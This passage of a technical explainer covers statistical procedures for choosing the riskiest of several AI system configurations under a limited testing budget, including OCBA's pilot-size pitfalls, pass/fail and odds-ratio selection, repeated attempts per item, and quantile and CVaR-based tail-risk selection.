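| Kim and Nelson's procedure | α, δ and normal outcomes | PCS of at least 1 − α if the lead is at least δ | Pilot size |

For the five configurations and 2,000 runs, the chance of failing to select A is about 2.8% with an equal split, 1.2% with Successive Rejects and 0.6% with Sequential Halving. OCBA's target allocation also gives about 0.6%, and the long-run shares of top-two sampling give about 0.4%. These last two figures are optimistic because a real procedure has to find those shares from noisy estimates. Successive Rejects and Sequential Halving need no estimates of the gaps or variances, so Sequential Halving is a strong choice for an evaluator who doesn't want to tune anything.

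Zhao and colleagues call fixed-budget guarantees "unverifiable" because the algorithm never has to show that its selection is good. After Successive Rejects finishes, the evaluator can still apply the Track-and-Stop test to the results. In the example, the evidence for A over B would typically be about 2.6, well below the 12.7 needed for a 95% guarantee. Successive Rejects would nearly always have selected the right configuration, but the evaluator could not certify it by this test.

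## Limits on learning the optimal allocation

A procedure has to estimate the optimal allocation from the same runs it is allocating. If its early estimates for a candidate are badly wrong, it can give that candidate too few runs to correct them.

### How a small pilot causes a permanent error

Suppose the evaluator applies OCBA to the five configurations after a pilot of 10 runs each. Configuration A, which fails 30% of the time, passes all 10 with probability 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. If it does, its sample variance is zero, so OCBA gives it none of the remaining runs. Its estimated failure rate then stays at zero, however much budget remains.

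One failure in the pilot would be enough for A to get more runs. If A, B, C and D failed 1, 3, 2 and 1 times and E never failed, A's target would be about 6% of all runs, and A would get its next run once the total passed about 175.

The chance that A passes every pilot run is therefore a floor below which OCBA's error cannot fall, whatever the budget. An equal split has no such floor, so it eventually does better:

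| Pilot runs per configuration | Chance that A passes all of them | Total budget at which an equal split errs that rarely |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | about 500 |
| 10 | 2.8% | about 2,000 |
| 20 | 0.08% | about 5,400 |
| 50 | 0.000002% | about 16,500 |

With a pilot of 10, OCBA does no better than the equal split at 2,000 runs, but increasing the pilot to 50 makes the floor far too low to matter.

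### OCBA with a fixed pilot size

For normal outcomes, a sample variance can be tiny but never exactly zero, so every candidate eventually gets more runs. Wu and Zhou (2018), in *Analyzing and Provably Improving Fixed Budget Ranking and Selection Algorithms*, prove that OCBA's shares converge to their targets as the budget T grows, whatever the pilot size n₀. They also prove that if n₀ stays fixed, the probability of incorrect selection (PICS) is at least

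C · T^(−(k−1)(n₀−1))

for some positive constant C. A power of T shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so the exponent of PICS is zero even though the allocation ends up where it should.

The proof considers a pilot in which an inferior candidate leads and all the others have sample standard deviations of order 1/T. The formula then gives each of the others fewer than the n₀ runs they have already had, so the false leader gets the whole remaining budget. The chance that a sample standard deviation falls below a small number a shrinks only like a^(n₀−1), so with a of order 1/T, the chance of such a pilot shrinks only like a power of T.

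With five candidates and a pilot of 10, the power is 36, so the bound is negligible at any realistic budget. But the real error can be much larger, because the proof requires four candidates to freeze at once, while freezing only the best one is enough to cause a mistake.

Komiyama, Tsuchiya and Honda (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Algorithms for Fixed-Budget Best Arm Identification*, give a more general reason why a short pilot is a problem. After √T runs, the chance of misjudging a mean by more than ε is roughly exp(−cε²√T), where c is a constant. This falls to zero much more slowly than the exp(−cT) error probability of a good fixed allocation, so mistakes from the pilot eventually dominate. To make them comparably rare, the pilot must use a fixed fraction of the budget.

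Wu and Zhou prove that such a pilot makes OCBA's error fall exponentially again. They compared a 20% pilot with the usual 10 runs per candidate on six problems with normal outcomes, at budgets from 200 to 4,000 runs. The larger pilot gave a higher probability of correct selection at every budget on all six. They also tested a version that used the larger pilot and then assigned each run to a candidate at random, with the estimated shares as probabilities. On two problems, ordinary OCBA needed about three times as many runs as this version to reach a 95% probability of correct selection. In both, the best candidate's standard deviation was four or five times that of its rivals. Risk testing has a smaller imbalance of this kind, because the riskiest configuration is also the noisiest when all failure rates are below one half.

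### Why tracking the optimal shares is not enough

*Large Deviations in Ranking and Selection*, a December 2026 draft by Li and Wan, proves that in many settings even a better procedure than OCBA cannot avoid this difficulty without a large pilot. The results cover every procedure that is consistent and tracks the optimal allocation. A procedure is consistent if its probability of correct selection tends to 1 on every problem in the class. It tracks the optimal allocation if its shares converge to those with the largest exponent on every problem.

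The proof compares the true problem P with another problem Q that has a different best candidate. Let wᵢ(Q) be the share of runs that candidate i gets in the long run under Q, and let KL(Qᵢ‖Pᵢ) be the average evidence per run that the data come from Qᵢ and not Pᵢ. (For pass/fail outcomes, this is the function d used in Track-and-Stop.) The lemma then states that

exponent of PICS under P ≤ Σ wᵢ(Q) · KL(Qᵢ‖Pᵢ).

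A consistent procedure nearly always selects Q's best candidate when Q is true, but that selection is an error when P is true. If sampling under Q produces little evidence against P, then P can generate similar data fairly often, and those data lead the procedure to select the wrong candidate.

In the running example, let Q be the same as P except that A fails only 0.1% of the time. Under Q, B is the riskiest and C is its close rival, so the optimal allocation concentrates on those two. An inequality in Li and Wan's draft limits A's share to about 0.5%. Each run of A carries about 0.35 units of evidence against its rate under P, 0.30, and runs of the other four configurations carry none because their rates are the same under P and Q. The exponent under P is therefore at most 1.8 per 1,000 runs, below the 2.08 that the best fixed allocation achieves. If A's rate under Q is one in a million,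 the limit falls to 0.7, and it goes to zero as that rate does.

The construction is even simpler for normal outcomes with unknown variances. It raises the mean of any inferior candidate j above the best and shrinks its standard deviation to s. Candidate j is then the leader, and the balance condition for the leader makes its optimal share at most s/σ_min, where σ_min is the smallest standard deviation among the others. The evidence per run grows only like ln(1/s). The product of the share and the evidence per run is of order s · ln(1/s), which goes to zero with s, so the exponent under P must be zero. In practice, this happens when an inferior candidate's first results are high and almost identical. A procedure that tracks the optimal shares then gives that candidate hardly any more runs.

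The table shows when the error can fall exponentially for at least one procedure that is consistent and tracks the optimal shares.

| Outcomes | Two candidates | Three or more, all means different | Three or more, two inferior means tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, known variances | Yes | Yes | No |
| Normal, unknown variances | No | No | No |
| Exponential | Yes | No | No |
| Poisson | No | No | No |
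| Pass/fail | No | No | No |

Ties cause trouble because a tiny change can make one of the tied candidates the best, with the other just behind it. The optimal allocation then uses almost the entire sampling budget to separate that pair, leaving almost nothing for a formerly best candidate that had unlucky samples.

Errors can keep falling even when the exponent is zero. An error of exp(−√T), for example, has a zero exponent but is below 10⁻⁴³ at 10,000 runs. If outcomes were pass/fail, A and B were the only candidates, and Q again changed only A, then A's failure rate under Q would have to be below 10⁻⁴⁸⁰ before the limit fell below the exponent of the best fixed split. With five configurations, a rate of 0.1% is low enough, because B and C can both be contenders for best while A gets no runs.

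### Reserving part of the budget for an equal split

Li and Wan show that combining the two approaches can beat both. Their procedure splits a fraction 1 − λ of the budget equally and uses the rest to track the estimated optimal shares, keeping the pilot data. For pass/fail outcomes and sufficiently small λ, its exponent is exactly

1 + (k/2 − 1)λ

times that of an equal split of the whole budget. The formula has an intuitive explanation. An error typically occurs when one rival's sample mean catches up with the leader's. The tracking stage treats this as a near-tie and gives each of the two about half of its runs. Each therefore receives (1 − λ)/k + λ/2 of the total budget, which is 1 + (k/2 − 1)λ times an equal share.

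With five configurations and λ = 0.1, the exponent would be 15% higher than the equal split's. With two pass/fail candidates, there is no gain, because the equal split already gives each half. For normal outcomes, even with unknown variances, the combination improves on an equal split when there are at least three candidates, or two with different variances. How small λ must be depends on the true means and variances, so the evaluator can't check beforehand whether λ is small enough. Another version for pass/fail outcomes needs no preset budget. After each run, its target allocation is a weighted average of equal shares and the estimated optimal shares.

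Li and Wan also ran simulations at budgets from 50 to 2,400 runs, with 200,000 repetitions for each estimate. They tested BOLD, modified complete expected improvement and a version of OCBA that uses the exact optimal shares. Without a large pilot, each procedure began with two runs per candidate. In one problem, three candidates had means of 1, 0 and −0.5 and a variance of 0.5. As the budget grew, the estimated exponents fell close to zero when the procedures had to estimate the variances, but stayed positive when the variances were given.

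The researchers then gave each procedure a pilot of half the budget on the same problem, with unknown variances. At 2,400 runs, the estimated exponent was about 0.21 for all three, compared with 0.17 for an equal split and 0.22 for the best fixed allocation. These figures confirm the theory, but the problem is easy. Even an exponent of 0.17 corresponds to an error probability of about 10⁻¹⁷⁷ at 2,400 runs, so the differences give no practical reason to choose one procedure over another. A pilot of two runs is also unusually small, since Wu and Zhou cite 5 to 20 as the common recommendation.

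### No procedure is best on every problem

These results leave open whether a procedure that doesn't track the optimal shares could match the best fixed allocation everywhere. Degenne (2023), in *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification*, proves that this is impossible even for two pass/fail candidates. Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, measures the shortfall for three or more. For pass/fail outcomes, among others, every consistent procedure faces some problem on which the best fixed allocation's exponent is at least

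1 + Σ 1/(1 + √(j − 1))², summed over j from 3 to k,

times its own. With five candidates, this factor is 1.42, so the procedure achieves at most 71% of the best exponent on that problem. The proof sets up several problems that differ from a common baseline in different candidates. Ruling out each one requires runs of the candidates that changed, and no single allocation can supply enough runs for all of them.

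Goldberger's theorem applies to all consistent procedures but guarantees a shortfall on only some problems. Li and Wan's theorem applies only to procedures that track the optimal shares, but it shows that for pass/fail outcomes these procedures have an exponent of zero on every problem.

An earlier result concerns hardness measured by H, the sum of the inverse squared gaps. In *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, Carpentier and Locatelli prove that, for large enough budgets, every procedure has an error of at least

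(1/6) · exp(−400T/(H ln k))

on some problem. Researchers had often assumed that exp(−T/H) was attainable up to constants. The extra ln k in the denominator is the price of not knowing H, and Successive Rejects pays no more than this, apart from constant factors. *On Best-Arm Identification with a Fixed Budget in Non-Parametric Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) points out that the bound concerns a single problem from a known collection of k, so it doesn't limit performance on every problem. The constant of 400 also makes it useless for predicting an actual error rate.

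Fixed-precision selection has no such obstacle, since Track-and-Stop approaches the minimum average number of runs on every problem as α shrinks. Rare unlucky starts barely change this average, but they can account for most of a very small error probability, which is the measure used with a fixed budget.

A procedure could instead aim for the best worst-case exponent relative to a chosen hardness measure. Komiyama and colleagues describe an algorithm that achieves this, but it requires too much computation to be practical. They also trained a neural network to approximate a related rule. The network outperformed existing algorithms in their simulations but has no proven guarantee.

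Degenne proves that, with k configurations, the equal split's exponent is always at least 1/k of the best fixed allocation's. If 2,000 runs are split equally among five configurations, each gets 400, which is at least as many as it could get from any division of a 400-run budget. In the running example, the equal split achieves 44% of the largest exponent, compared with the guaranteed 20%.

### What this means at realistic budgets

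These results are compatible with OCBA's good record in simulations. Wu and Zhou note that an equal split must eventually overtake OCBA with a fixed pilot, but often only when both procedures' errors are already close to zero. Li and Wan also say that their results don't contradict the evidence that OCBA performs well at finite budgets. A zero exponent is therefore a poor reason to abandon OCBA for an equal split when the budget is 2,000 runs.

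This is a good reason to avoid a tiny pilot, and the running example suggests that a larger one needn't reduce accuracy. Suppose the evaluator spends 20% of the 2,000 runs on a pilot, or 80 per configuration, and uses the rest to bring A, B and C to OCBA's proportions. The final counts are about 852 for A, 751 for B, 237 for C and 80 each for D and E. The chance of missing A is then about 0.4%, compared with 0.6% for OCBA's own targets, which give E only 12 runs. A pilot that uses half the budget raises the error to about 0.7%, still a quarter of the equal split's 2.8%. These figures assume that the later stage finds the right proportions, but a larger pilot makes that more likely.

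A pilot stage that uses a fifth of the budget may still be too small when failures are rare. If the riskiest configuration fails 2% of the time, it has about a 20% chance of passing all 80 pilot runs and receiving no further runs. Preventing this requires a variance estimate that stays above zero even when every pilot run passes.

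## Selection with pass/fail outcomes

Many AI evaluations record only whether an attack succeeded or an agent completed its task. If each run fails with probability p, the variance of its outcome is p(1 − p), which is about p when failures are rare. The standard error of the observed failure rate after n runs is then about √(p/n), or 1/√(np) as a fraction of p. Relative accuracy therefore depends on np, the expected number of failures, so even thousands of runs can provide very little information if few failures are expected.

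### Observed rates of exactly 0 or 1

OCBA's target for E was 12 of the 2,000 runs. E fails 5% of the time, so it passes all 12 with probability 0.95¹², or 54%. Its estimated variance is then zero, and its target falls to zero runs. If it fails once, which has a probability of 34%, the estimated variance is 0.076. That is the closest estimate 12 runs can give, and it is about 60% above the true value of 0.0475.

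Dropping E does no harm, because E is the safest, but a small pilot can remove A in the same way. The same problem occurs at high failure rates. A configuration that fails 95% of the time has a 54% chance of failing all 12 runs, and OCBA then gives it no more runs, so its observed failure rate stays at 1. A rival that truly fails 98% of the time can't overtake it after passing even once, because the rival's observed rate will always be below 1.

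One fix is to estimate each rate with a Beta prior, a distribution over rates between 0 and 1 that is easy to update by counting. Under the uniform prior, f failures in n runs give an estimated rate of (f + 1)/(n + 2). E's twelve passes then give 0.071 instead of 0, which raises its target to about 20 runs, so sampling of E resumes. If E kept passing, its target would fall and sampling would stop at about 15 runs. A larger budget would restart it, but the estimated variance after n straight passes is about 1/n, so the runs given to a configuration that never fails grow only with the square root of the budget. An unlucky A would eventually get more runs, though too slowly for the error to fall exponentially.

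Another repair is to give every configuration a minimum number of runs. A configuration with failure rate p needs at least ln(0.001)/ln(1 − p) runs to have at most a 0.1% chance of passing them all. That is 20 runs for a failure rate of 0.30, 342 for 0.02 and 6,905 for 0.001. When failures are rare, the minimum alone can use up the budget.

*Large Deviations in Ranking and Selection* uses a stricter safeguard for pass/fail data. Its procedure returns to equal shares whenever any observed rate is exactly 0 or 1. For E, the equal-share phase would last about 20 runs on average. If one of the five configurations never failed, the procedure would split the whole budget equally.

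### Differences and odds ratios

*Selecting the Best One of Several Binomial Populations* (Sobel and Huyett, 1957) adapts Bechhofer's single-stage procedure to pass/fail outcomes, breaking ties at random. Its tables give the smallest number of runs per candidate that guarantees a chosen PCS whenever the two highest pass rates differ by at least d. In an example from Georgia Tech's course slides *Comparing Systems*, four candidates with d = 0.10 and a PCS of 95% need 212 runs each. Bechhofer's normal formula gives 213 if the variance is 0.25.

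The two figures agree because the guarantee has to cover rates near one half, where the variance is largest. Sobel and Huyett also give a version for experimenters with prior knowledge of the rates. If our evaluator knew that no configuration failed more than 30% of the time, the requirement for a lead of 0.06 would fall from 648 runs each to about 510, by the normal approximation.

A fixed difference is a poor way to define the indifference zone when failure rates are small. The smallest d in the 1957 tables is 0.05, so the guarantee never applies to candidates that all fail less than 5% of the time. Bechhofer, Kiefer and Sobel (1968) defined the zone by the odds ratio instead. The odds of failure are p/(1 − p), and the guarantee applies when the riskiest candidate's odds are at least θ times those of the next. For small rates, the odds ratio is nearly the ratio of the rates. The table compares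 the two measures and gives the number of runs per candidate needed to order a pair correctly 95% of the time under the normal approximation.

| Failure rates | Difference | Odds ratio | Runs per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.44 | 0.06 | 1.27 | 373 |
| 0.07 and 0.01 | 0.06 | 7.45 | 56 |
| 0.50 and 0.333 | 0.167 | 2.00 | 46 |
| 0.001 and 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 2.00 | 16,200 |

To cover the last pair with a difference zone, the evaluator would have to set d = 0.0005. The guarantee would then also have to cover 0.5000 against 0.4995, and covering that pair takes 5.4 million runs per candidate.

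The 1968 procedure runs every candidate once per round. Let Y be the leader's number of failures so far and Yᵢ that of rival i. Sampling stops when

Σ θ^(−(Y − Yᵢ)) ≤ (1 − P)/P,

where P is the required PCS and the sum runs over the rivals. This is the same as stopping when Frazier's score for the leader reaches P, with θ in place of exp(δ/σ²) and no elimination.

With two candidates, θ = 2 and P = 0.95, the rule stops when one candidate has five more failures than the other, however many runs that takes. Rounds in which both pass or both fail don't change the difference. In each of the other rounds, if the true odds ratio is 2, the riskier candidate is the one that fails with probability 2/3. The riskier candidate's failures minus the other's therefore follow a random walk that reaches +5 before −5 with probability 32/33, or 97%. Stopping at a difference of four would give only 16/17, or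 94%, which is below P.

The walk takes about 14 informative rounds on average. At rates of 0.50 and 0.333, half of all rounds are informative, so the procedure needs about 28 rounds. At 0.001 and 0.0005, only one round in 667 is informative, so it needs about 9,400. That is well below 16,200, but the number of rounds has no upper limit. For the five configurations, with θ set to 1.36, A's true odds ratio over B, the expected path ends after about 168 rounds, or 840 runs in total.

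The same rule can guarantee a difference if θ is set to the smallest odds ratio that any pair with that difference can have. Hoel and Sobel, in *Comparisons of Sequential Procedures for Selecting the Best Binomial Population*, simulated it with three candidates, a required PCS of 95% and two rivals whose success rates were 0.2 below the best. It used 75 to 82 runs in total whatever the rates. When the best rate was 0.55, the selection was correct 95.7% of the time. When the best rate was 0.20 and the others were 0, it was correct in all 1,000 trials, so the procedure took more runs than it needed.

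Hoel and Sobel also tested play-the-winner sampling, which clinical researchers developed to give fewer patients the worse treatment. It stays with a treatment after each success and switches after each failure. In risk testing, a success is an attack that works. When the highest success rate was 0.20, the two best play-the-winner rules needed about 185 runs, compared with 75 for the round-by-round rule, so they are a bad choice for attacks that seldom work. They needed only about 20 runs when the highest rate was 1, while the round-by-round rule needed about 80.

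### Stopping when the leader can't be caught

Pass/fail outcomes allow the evaluator to stop early in a way that normal outcomes don't. If each candidate is due a fixed number of runs, its final count can't exceed its current count plus its remaining runs. Under curtailment, the evaluator stops once no rival can do better than tie with the leader. In the Georgia Tech example, after 180 of the 212 runs, the leader has 130 failures and the runner-up has 97. With 32 runs left, the runner-up can reach at most 129.

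Stopping when a tie is still possible leaves the PCS unchanged, even though it selects the leader in cases where the original procedure would break a tie at random. *Equal probability of correct selection for bernoulli selection procedures* gives a general theorem that explains why. With two candidates, swapping their records in any sequence of results that would have ended in a tie produces an equally likely sequence, because both have the same number of failures. The other candidate wins in the swapped sequence, so over all such sequences early stopping selects each candidate half the time, as random tie-breaking would.

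With equal sampling, curtailment would save only about 22 of the 400 runs per configuration in the running example. For rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, it would save about 8 of 16,200, because the lead is so small. Bechhofer and Kulkarni's adaptive version can choose which candidate to run next. If the evaluator always runs the candidate with fewer failures so far, the safer one finishes its 16,200 runs with about 8 failures, and by then the riskier one has had about as many in only 8,000 or 9,000 runs. The total falls from about 32,400 runs to about 25,000, with the same PCS. In *Optimal Properties of the Bechhofer-Kulkarni Bernoulli Selection Procedure*, Kulkarni and Jennison (1986) describe a procedure for three or more candidates and prove that it minimises the expected total when all the rates are small.

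### The exact exponent

For pass/fail outcomes, Glynn and Juneja's price per run of an observed rate near x, when the true rate is p, is d(x, p), the same function that Track-and-Stop uses. If two candidates with rates p and q each get a share s of the runs, the cheapest meeting point is where the log-odds are halfway between theirs, and the exponent for the pair is

G = −2s · ln(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))).

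For A and B under the equal split, s is 0.2, and the observed rates are most likely to meet at 0.269. The exponent is 0.9165 per 1,000 runs, negligibly different from the 0.9174 given by the normal approximation.

The normal approximation is much worse for E under OCBA's allocation. A's observed rate hardly moves after 904 runs, so E's would have to rise from 0.05 to about 0.30 for E to overtake A. The probability of this falls exponentially with the number of runs of E, at an exact rate of 0.32 per run, but the normal formula gives 0.66. The formula uses a variance of 0.0475 throughout, whereas the variance at a rate of 0.30 is 0.21. E therefore needs about twice as many runs as the formula suggests, which is why its true chance of overtaking A was so much higher than the normal estimate.

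Once only two candidates remain, an equal split is hard to improve on. *On the Complexity of A/B Testing* (2014) finds that its error exponent is very close to the best possible for pass/fail outcomes. In *On Universally Optimal Algorithms for A/B Testing*, Wang, Ariu and Proutiere (2023) prove that no algorithm does at least as well as the equal split on every pair of success rates and better on some pair. They also find problems with more than two candidates on which the equal split beats Successive Rejects.

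*On the Complexity of A/B Testing* also warns against stopping rules that use only the difference in observed rates, especially when both rates are near 0 or 1. Such a rule has to allow for the largest possible variance. For rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, it understates the evidence from each run by a factor of about 340.

### When failures are rare

The figure of 16,200 runs comes from requiring the gap to equal 1.645 standard deviations of the difference:

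n = 1.645² × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.0005 × 0.9995) / 0.0005² ≈ 16,200.

For any small failure rate p and a rival half as risky, this simplifies to n ≈ 16/p, so the evaluator needs enough runs to expect about 16 failures from one candidate and 8 from the other. If the failure rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the candidates tie about 35% of the time after 1,000 runs each, and the selection is correct only 64% of the time with ties broken at random. An automated judge's errors also matter at these rates, since a judge that wrongly flags one pass in a thousand would add as many false failures as the riskier candidate has real ones.

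Comparing two candidates with 16,200 runs each would cost about $60,000 at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 per run. Long agentic tests cost far more. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's cyber range, a simulated network for testing hacking ability, costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model. At $3,000 per attempt, the same comparison would cost nearly $100 million.

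Often no failures occur. If n independent runs all pass, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. For 400 runs, the limit is 0.75%, and for 12 runs it is 22%. A clean record doesn't show that the rate is zero, and the evaluator can't use it to rank two candidates that both passed every run.

But it does support a statement about good selection. If all five configurations pass all 400 of their runs, allowing a 1% chance of error for each gives an upper limit of 1.15% on all five failure rates at once. Whichever configuration the evaluator names as riskiest then has a failure rate within 1.15 percentage points of the highest, with 95% confidence. That may be good enough for minor faults but not for severe ones, because 400 passes aren't enough to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 0.001%.

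Another approach is to make the event more common. van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven language models that scored between 0.06% and 0.81% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and another seven that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The rare event here is a success, but the statistics are the same. To establish the true rankings, they used 4,096 runs per problem on AIME and 1,024 on the exam. They then gave the models part of a worked solution, which raised the scores and widened the gaps between models. One run per problem with this hint ranked the models about as accurately as five ordinary runs on AIME and six on the exam.

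The hints introduce a bias that more hinted runs don't remove. On AIME, the ranking became much less accurate when the models saw the whole solution. van Adrichem and colleagues therefore give ordinary runs more weight as the budget grows, and the advantage disappears by 128 runs per problem on AIME and 64 on the exam. They suggest starting agents partway through a successful attempt, but they haven't tried this in safety tests. The results could easily mislead in that setting, because if a configuration reliably refuses the first step of an attack, a test that starts after that step wouldn't count the refusal.

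### Repeated attempts at the same item

All these sample sizes assume independent runs. Twenty attempts at one test item provide independent evidence about that item but little evidence about others. If the evaluator wants to estimate a configuration's performance on a wider population of items, the number of items matters more than the number of attempts per item.

Suppose the test has m randomly chosen items with r attempts at each, and let ρ be the share of a run's variance that comes from differences between items. The test is then worth

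mr / (1 + (r − 1)ρ)

independent runs. If the items are all equally hard, ρ is 0 and every attempt counts. If the configuration always fails some items and always passes the rest, ρ is 1 and the test is worth only m runs. However many attempts the evaluator makes, the effective number never exceeds m/ρ.

Suppose A and B are each run 400 times, with ten attempts at each of 40 items, separate items for each configuration, and ρ = 0.3. The effective number of runs per configuration is 108, and the chance that B overtakes A rises from 2.8% to about 16%. Doubling the attempts per item raises the effective number only to 119, while doubling the items raises it to 216.

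The AIME figures illustrate how extreme this can be. Two years of the competition contain 60 problems, so 4,096 runs of each would be about 246,000 runs per model. If a model scored 0.81% by solving one problem 49% of the time and the others never, ρ would be 0.48 and the effective number of runs only about 124. The runs would measure the model's score on those 60 problems very precisely but would be little help in predicting its score on a new set.

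The evaluator can avoid estimating ρ separately by averaging the attempts at each item into one score. The standard deviation of these item scores divided by √m is the right standard error. OCBA can also use the item scores, with each item and its r attempts counting as one run.

If a configuration passes all 40 attempts at each of 50 items, the 3/n rule for 2,000 runs gives an upper limit of 0.15% on its average failure rate, but only for those 50 items. The test has only 50 independent draws from the population of items. Even if the configuration always failed on 5.8% of all items, the test would still have a 5% chance of including none of them.

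## Selecting by tail risk

The configuration that does the most harm on average may not have the worst rare outcomes. Suppose configuration X causes 1 unit of harm in 20% of runs, configuration Y causes 10 units in 1% of runs, and neither causes any harm otherwise. X has the higher mean, 0.20 against 0.10, so a procedure that compares means should select X. Over the worst 1% of runs, however, Y averages 10 units and X averages 1. Y's harm is also easy to miss, because a sample of 100 runs of Y has about a 37% chance of containing no harmful runs.

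### Quantiles and CVaR

The p-quantile of harm, known in finance as value at risk, is the smallest value x for which a run's harm is at most x with probability at least p. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average harm over the worst fraction τ of runs, for a chosen τ.

The choice of level can change the ranking under either measure. The 99% quantile is 1 for X and 0 for Y, because exactly 99% of Y's runs are harmless. The 99.5% quantile is 1 for X and 10 for Y. A quantile also ignores how bad the outcomes beyond it are, so Y's 99% quantile would still be 0 if its rare harm were 10,000. CVaR does count the size of those outcomes, and it changes more gradually:

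| Worst fraction of runs | CVaR of X | CVaR of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 |
| 5% | 1 | 2 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 100% (the mean) | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With pass/fail outcomes, CVaR at level τ is the smaller of r/τ and 1, where r is the failure rate, so it adds no information beyond r. All five configurations in the running example fail at least 5% of the time, so each has a CVaR of 1 at the 5% level. Tail measures are useful only when the evaluator scores how severe each failure is.

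### Allocating runs to compare quantiles

The fraction of n runs that fall below the true quantile ξ has variance p(1 − p)/n. Converting an error in this fraction into an error in harm means dividing by f(ξ), the density of outcomes at the quantile. The sample quantile therefore has variance of about

p(1 − p) / (n · f(ξ)²).

Where outcomes are sparse, having one more or one fewer run beyond the quantile changes the estimate a lot. For n runs with normal outcomes and a standard deviation of 1, the variance of the estimate is 1/n for the mean, about 14/n for the 99% quantile and about 88/n for the 99.9% quantile.

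Shin, Broadie and Zeevi (2022), in *Practical Nonparametric Sampling Strategies for Quantile-based Ordinal Optimization*, put this variance into the balance conditions for a fixed budget. The factor p(1 − p) cancels, and 1/fᵢ takes the place of the standard deviation σᵢ. If δᵢ is now the gap between the leader's quantile and rival i's, the conditions are:

- δᵢ² / [1/(N_b f_b²) + 1/(Nᵢfᵢ²)] is the same for every rival.
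- N_b f_b = √(Σ (Nᵢfᵢ)²), where the sum runs over the rivals.

If the leader gets far more runs than any rival, Nᵢ is roughly proportional to 1/(fᵢδᵢ)², as in OCBA. If two rivals have the same δᵢ, the one with half the density at its quantile then needs about four times as many runs.

The evaluator has to estimate these densities. Shin and colleagues do so by smoothing the observed outcomes near each estimated quantile. One version of their procedure solves the balance conditions at every stage. A faster version only checks which condition is out of balance, much as BOLD does. With 4,000 candidates, a stage took 206 seconds with the first version and 0.135 seconds with the faster one. A naive algorithm that estimates every candidate's whole distribution took 2,379 seconds.

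In tests with four normally distributed candidates, both versions selected correctly more often than the naive algorithm and an equal split. Tests with 400 candidates included only the faster version, and the equal split did much worse than it. The goal in these tests was to find the highest 10% or 1% quantile among candidates with equal means, which amounts to finding the safest candidate. The riskiest candidate would be the hardest to measure, because it would have the widest spread and so the lowest density at its quantile.

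Extreme outcomes affect sample quantiles less than sample means. Whether a sample quantile exceeds a given value depends only on how many runs fall above that value, not how far above. The error can therefore fall exponentially with the budget even when outcomes have heavy tails. Shin and colleagues contrast this with selection by means, where heavy tails make the error fall only as a power of the budget.

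Peng, Chen and colleagues (2021) take a Bayesian approach in *Efficient Sampling Allocation Procedures for Optimal Quantile Selection*, choosing each run for its immediate benefit. They prove that their procedures eventually find the best quantile under certain conditions, and report significant improvements in numerical experiments. According to Shin and colleagues, the theory relies heavily on outcomes being normally distributed, and one of the allocation rules can fail to converge for quantiles below the median.

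Assuming a normal distribution saves runs because the mean and variance then determine every quantile, so ordinary outcomes provide information about the tail. The assumption can be badly wrong for harm scores that are nearly always zero. A normal distribution with Y's mean and variance has a 99.5% quantile of about 2.7, but Y's actual 99.5% quantile is 10.

### Selecting by CVaR

The simplest CVaR procedures reuse Successive Rejects. CVaR-SR, from *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2019), keeps the same elimination schedule but ranks the remaining candidates by the average of their worst observed outcomes. It was designed to find the candidate with the lowest CVaR, so an evaluator looking for the riskiest candidate would instead discard the one with the lowest estimate in each phase. *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) reports that CVaR-SR's error bounds fall exponentially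 with the budget. *Statistically Robust, Risk-Averse Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) extends the approach to criteria that use both the mean and CVaR, and allows more than one candidate to be discarded per phase.

With 100 runs each of X and Y, the worst 1% is a single run. Y's worst run has a harm of 10 about 63% of the time, and otherwise the procedure wrongly selects X. With 300 runs each, the worst 1% is three runs, and the procedure selects Y if at least one of Y's three has a harm of 10. The chance of wrongly selecting X is then about 5%.

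The variance of a CVaR estimate depends on how much outcomes vary beyond the quantile ξ. It is approximately the variance of max(0, harm − ξ) divided by nτ², or about 21/n for normal outcomes at τ = 1%. An OCBA-type rule for CVaR would use this quantity in place of σᵢ². *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) applies the same idea within a single system by dividing runs among groups of situations. The squared error is about Σ σ_g²/n_g, where σ_g measures how much one run from group g can move the CVaR estimate. The sum is smallest when each group's runs are proportional to σ_g, so a group with variable but harmless outcomes gets few runs.

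When the budget is too small for a reliable selection, the evaluator can report a shortlist. *One-Shot Screening of Simulated Systems for Acceptability* (Zhao and Eckman, 2026) proposes a framework for this that works for means, quantiles and CVaR. It keeps every candidate that would be acceptable under at least one set of possible true values in a confidence region.

For the 99% quantile, with 400 runs of each of five configurations, this reasoning leads to a rule that drops any configuration whose highest harm score is below the tenth-highest score of another. The chance that all of the riskiest configuration's scores fall below its 99% quantile is at most 1.8%. For each of the other four, the chance that ten or more scores exceed its 99% quantile is at most 0.8%. These chances add up to at most 4.9%, so the shortlist contains the riskiest configuration with 95% confidence, whatever the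 distributions. This cautious rule may well leave all five on the list.

### Sampling the dangerous cases more often

Importance sampling makes rare outcomes more common in the test, then corrects for this by giving each run a weight equal to its probability in normal use divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose a configuration fails on 10% of one type of request, which makes up 1% of normal use, and never fails otherwise. Its overall failure rate is 0.1%. In 1,000 ordinary runs, the expected number of failures is one, and the standard error is as large as the failure rate. If half of the 1,000 runs use the risky type instead, about 50 fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.50 = 0.02, so the estimate is 50 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.1%. The standard error falls to 0.014 percentage points, which would take about 53,000 ordinary runs to match.

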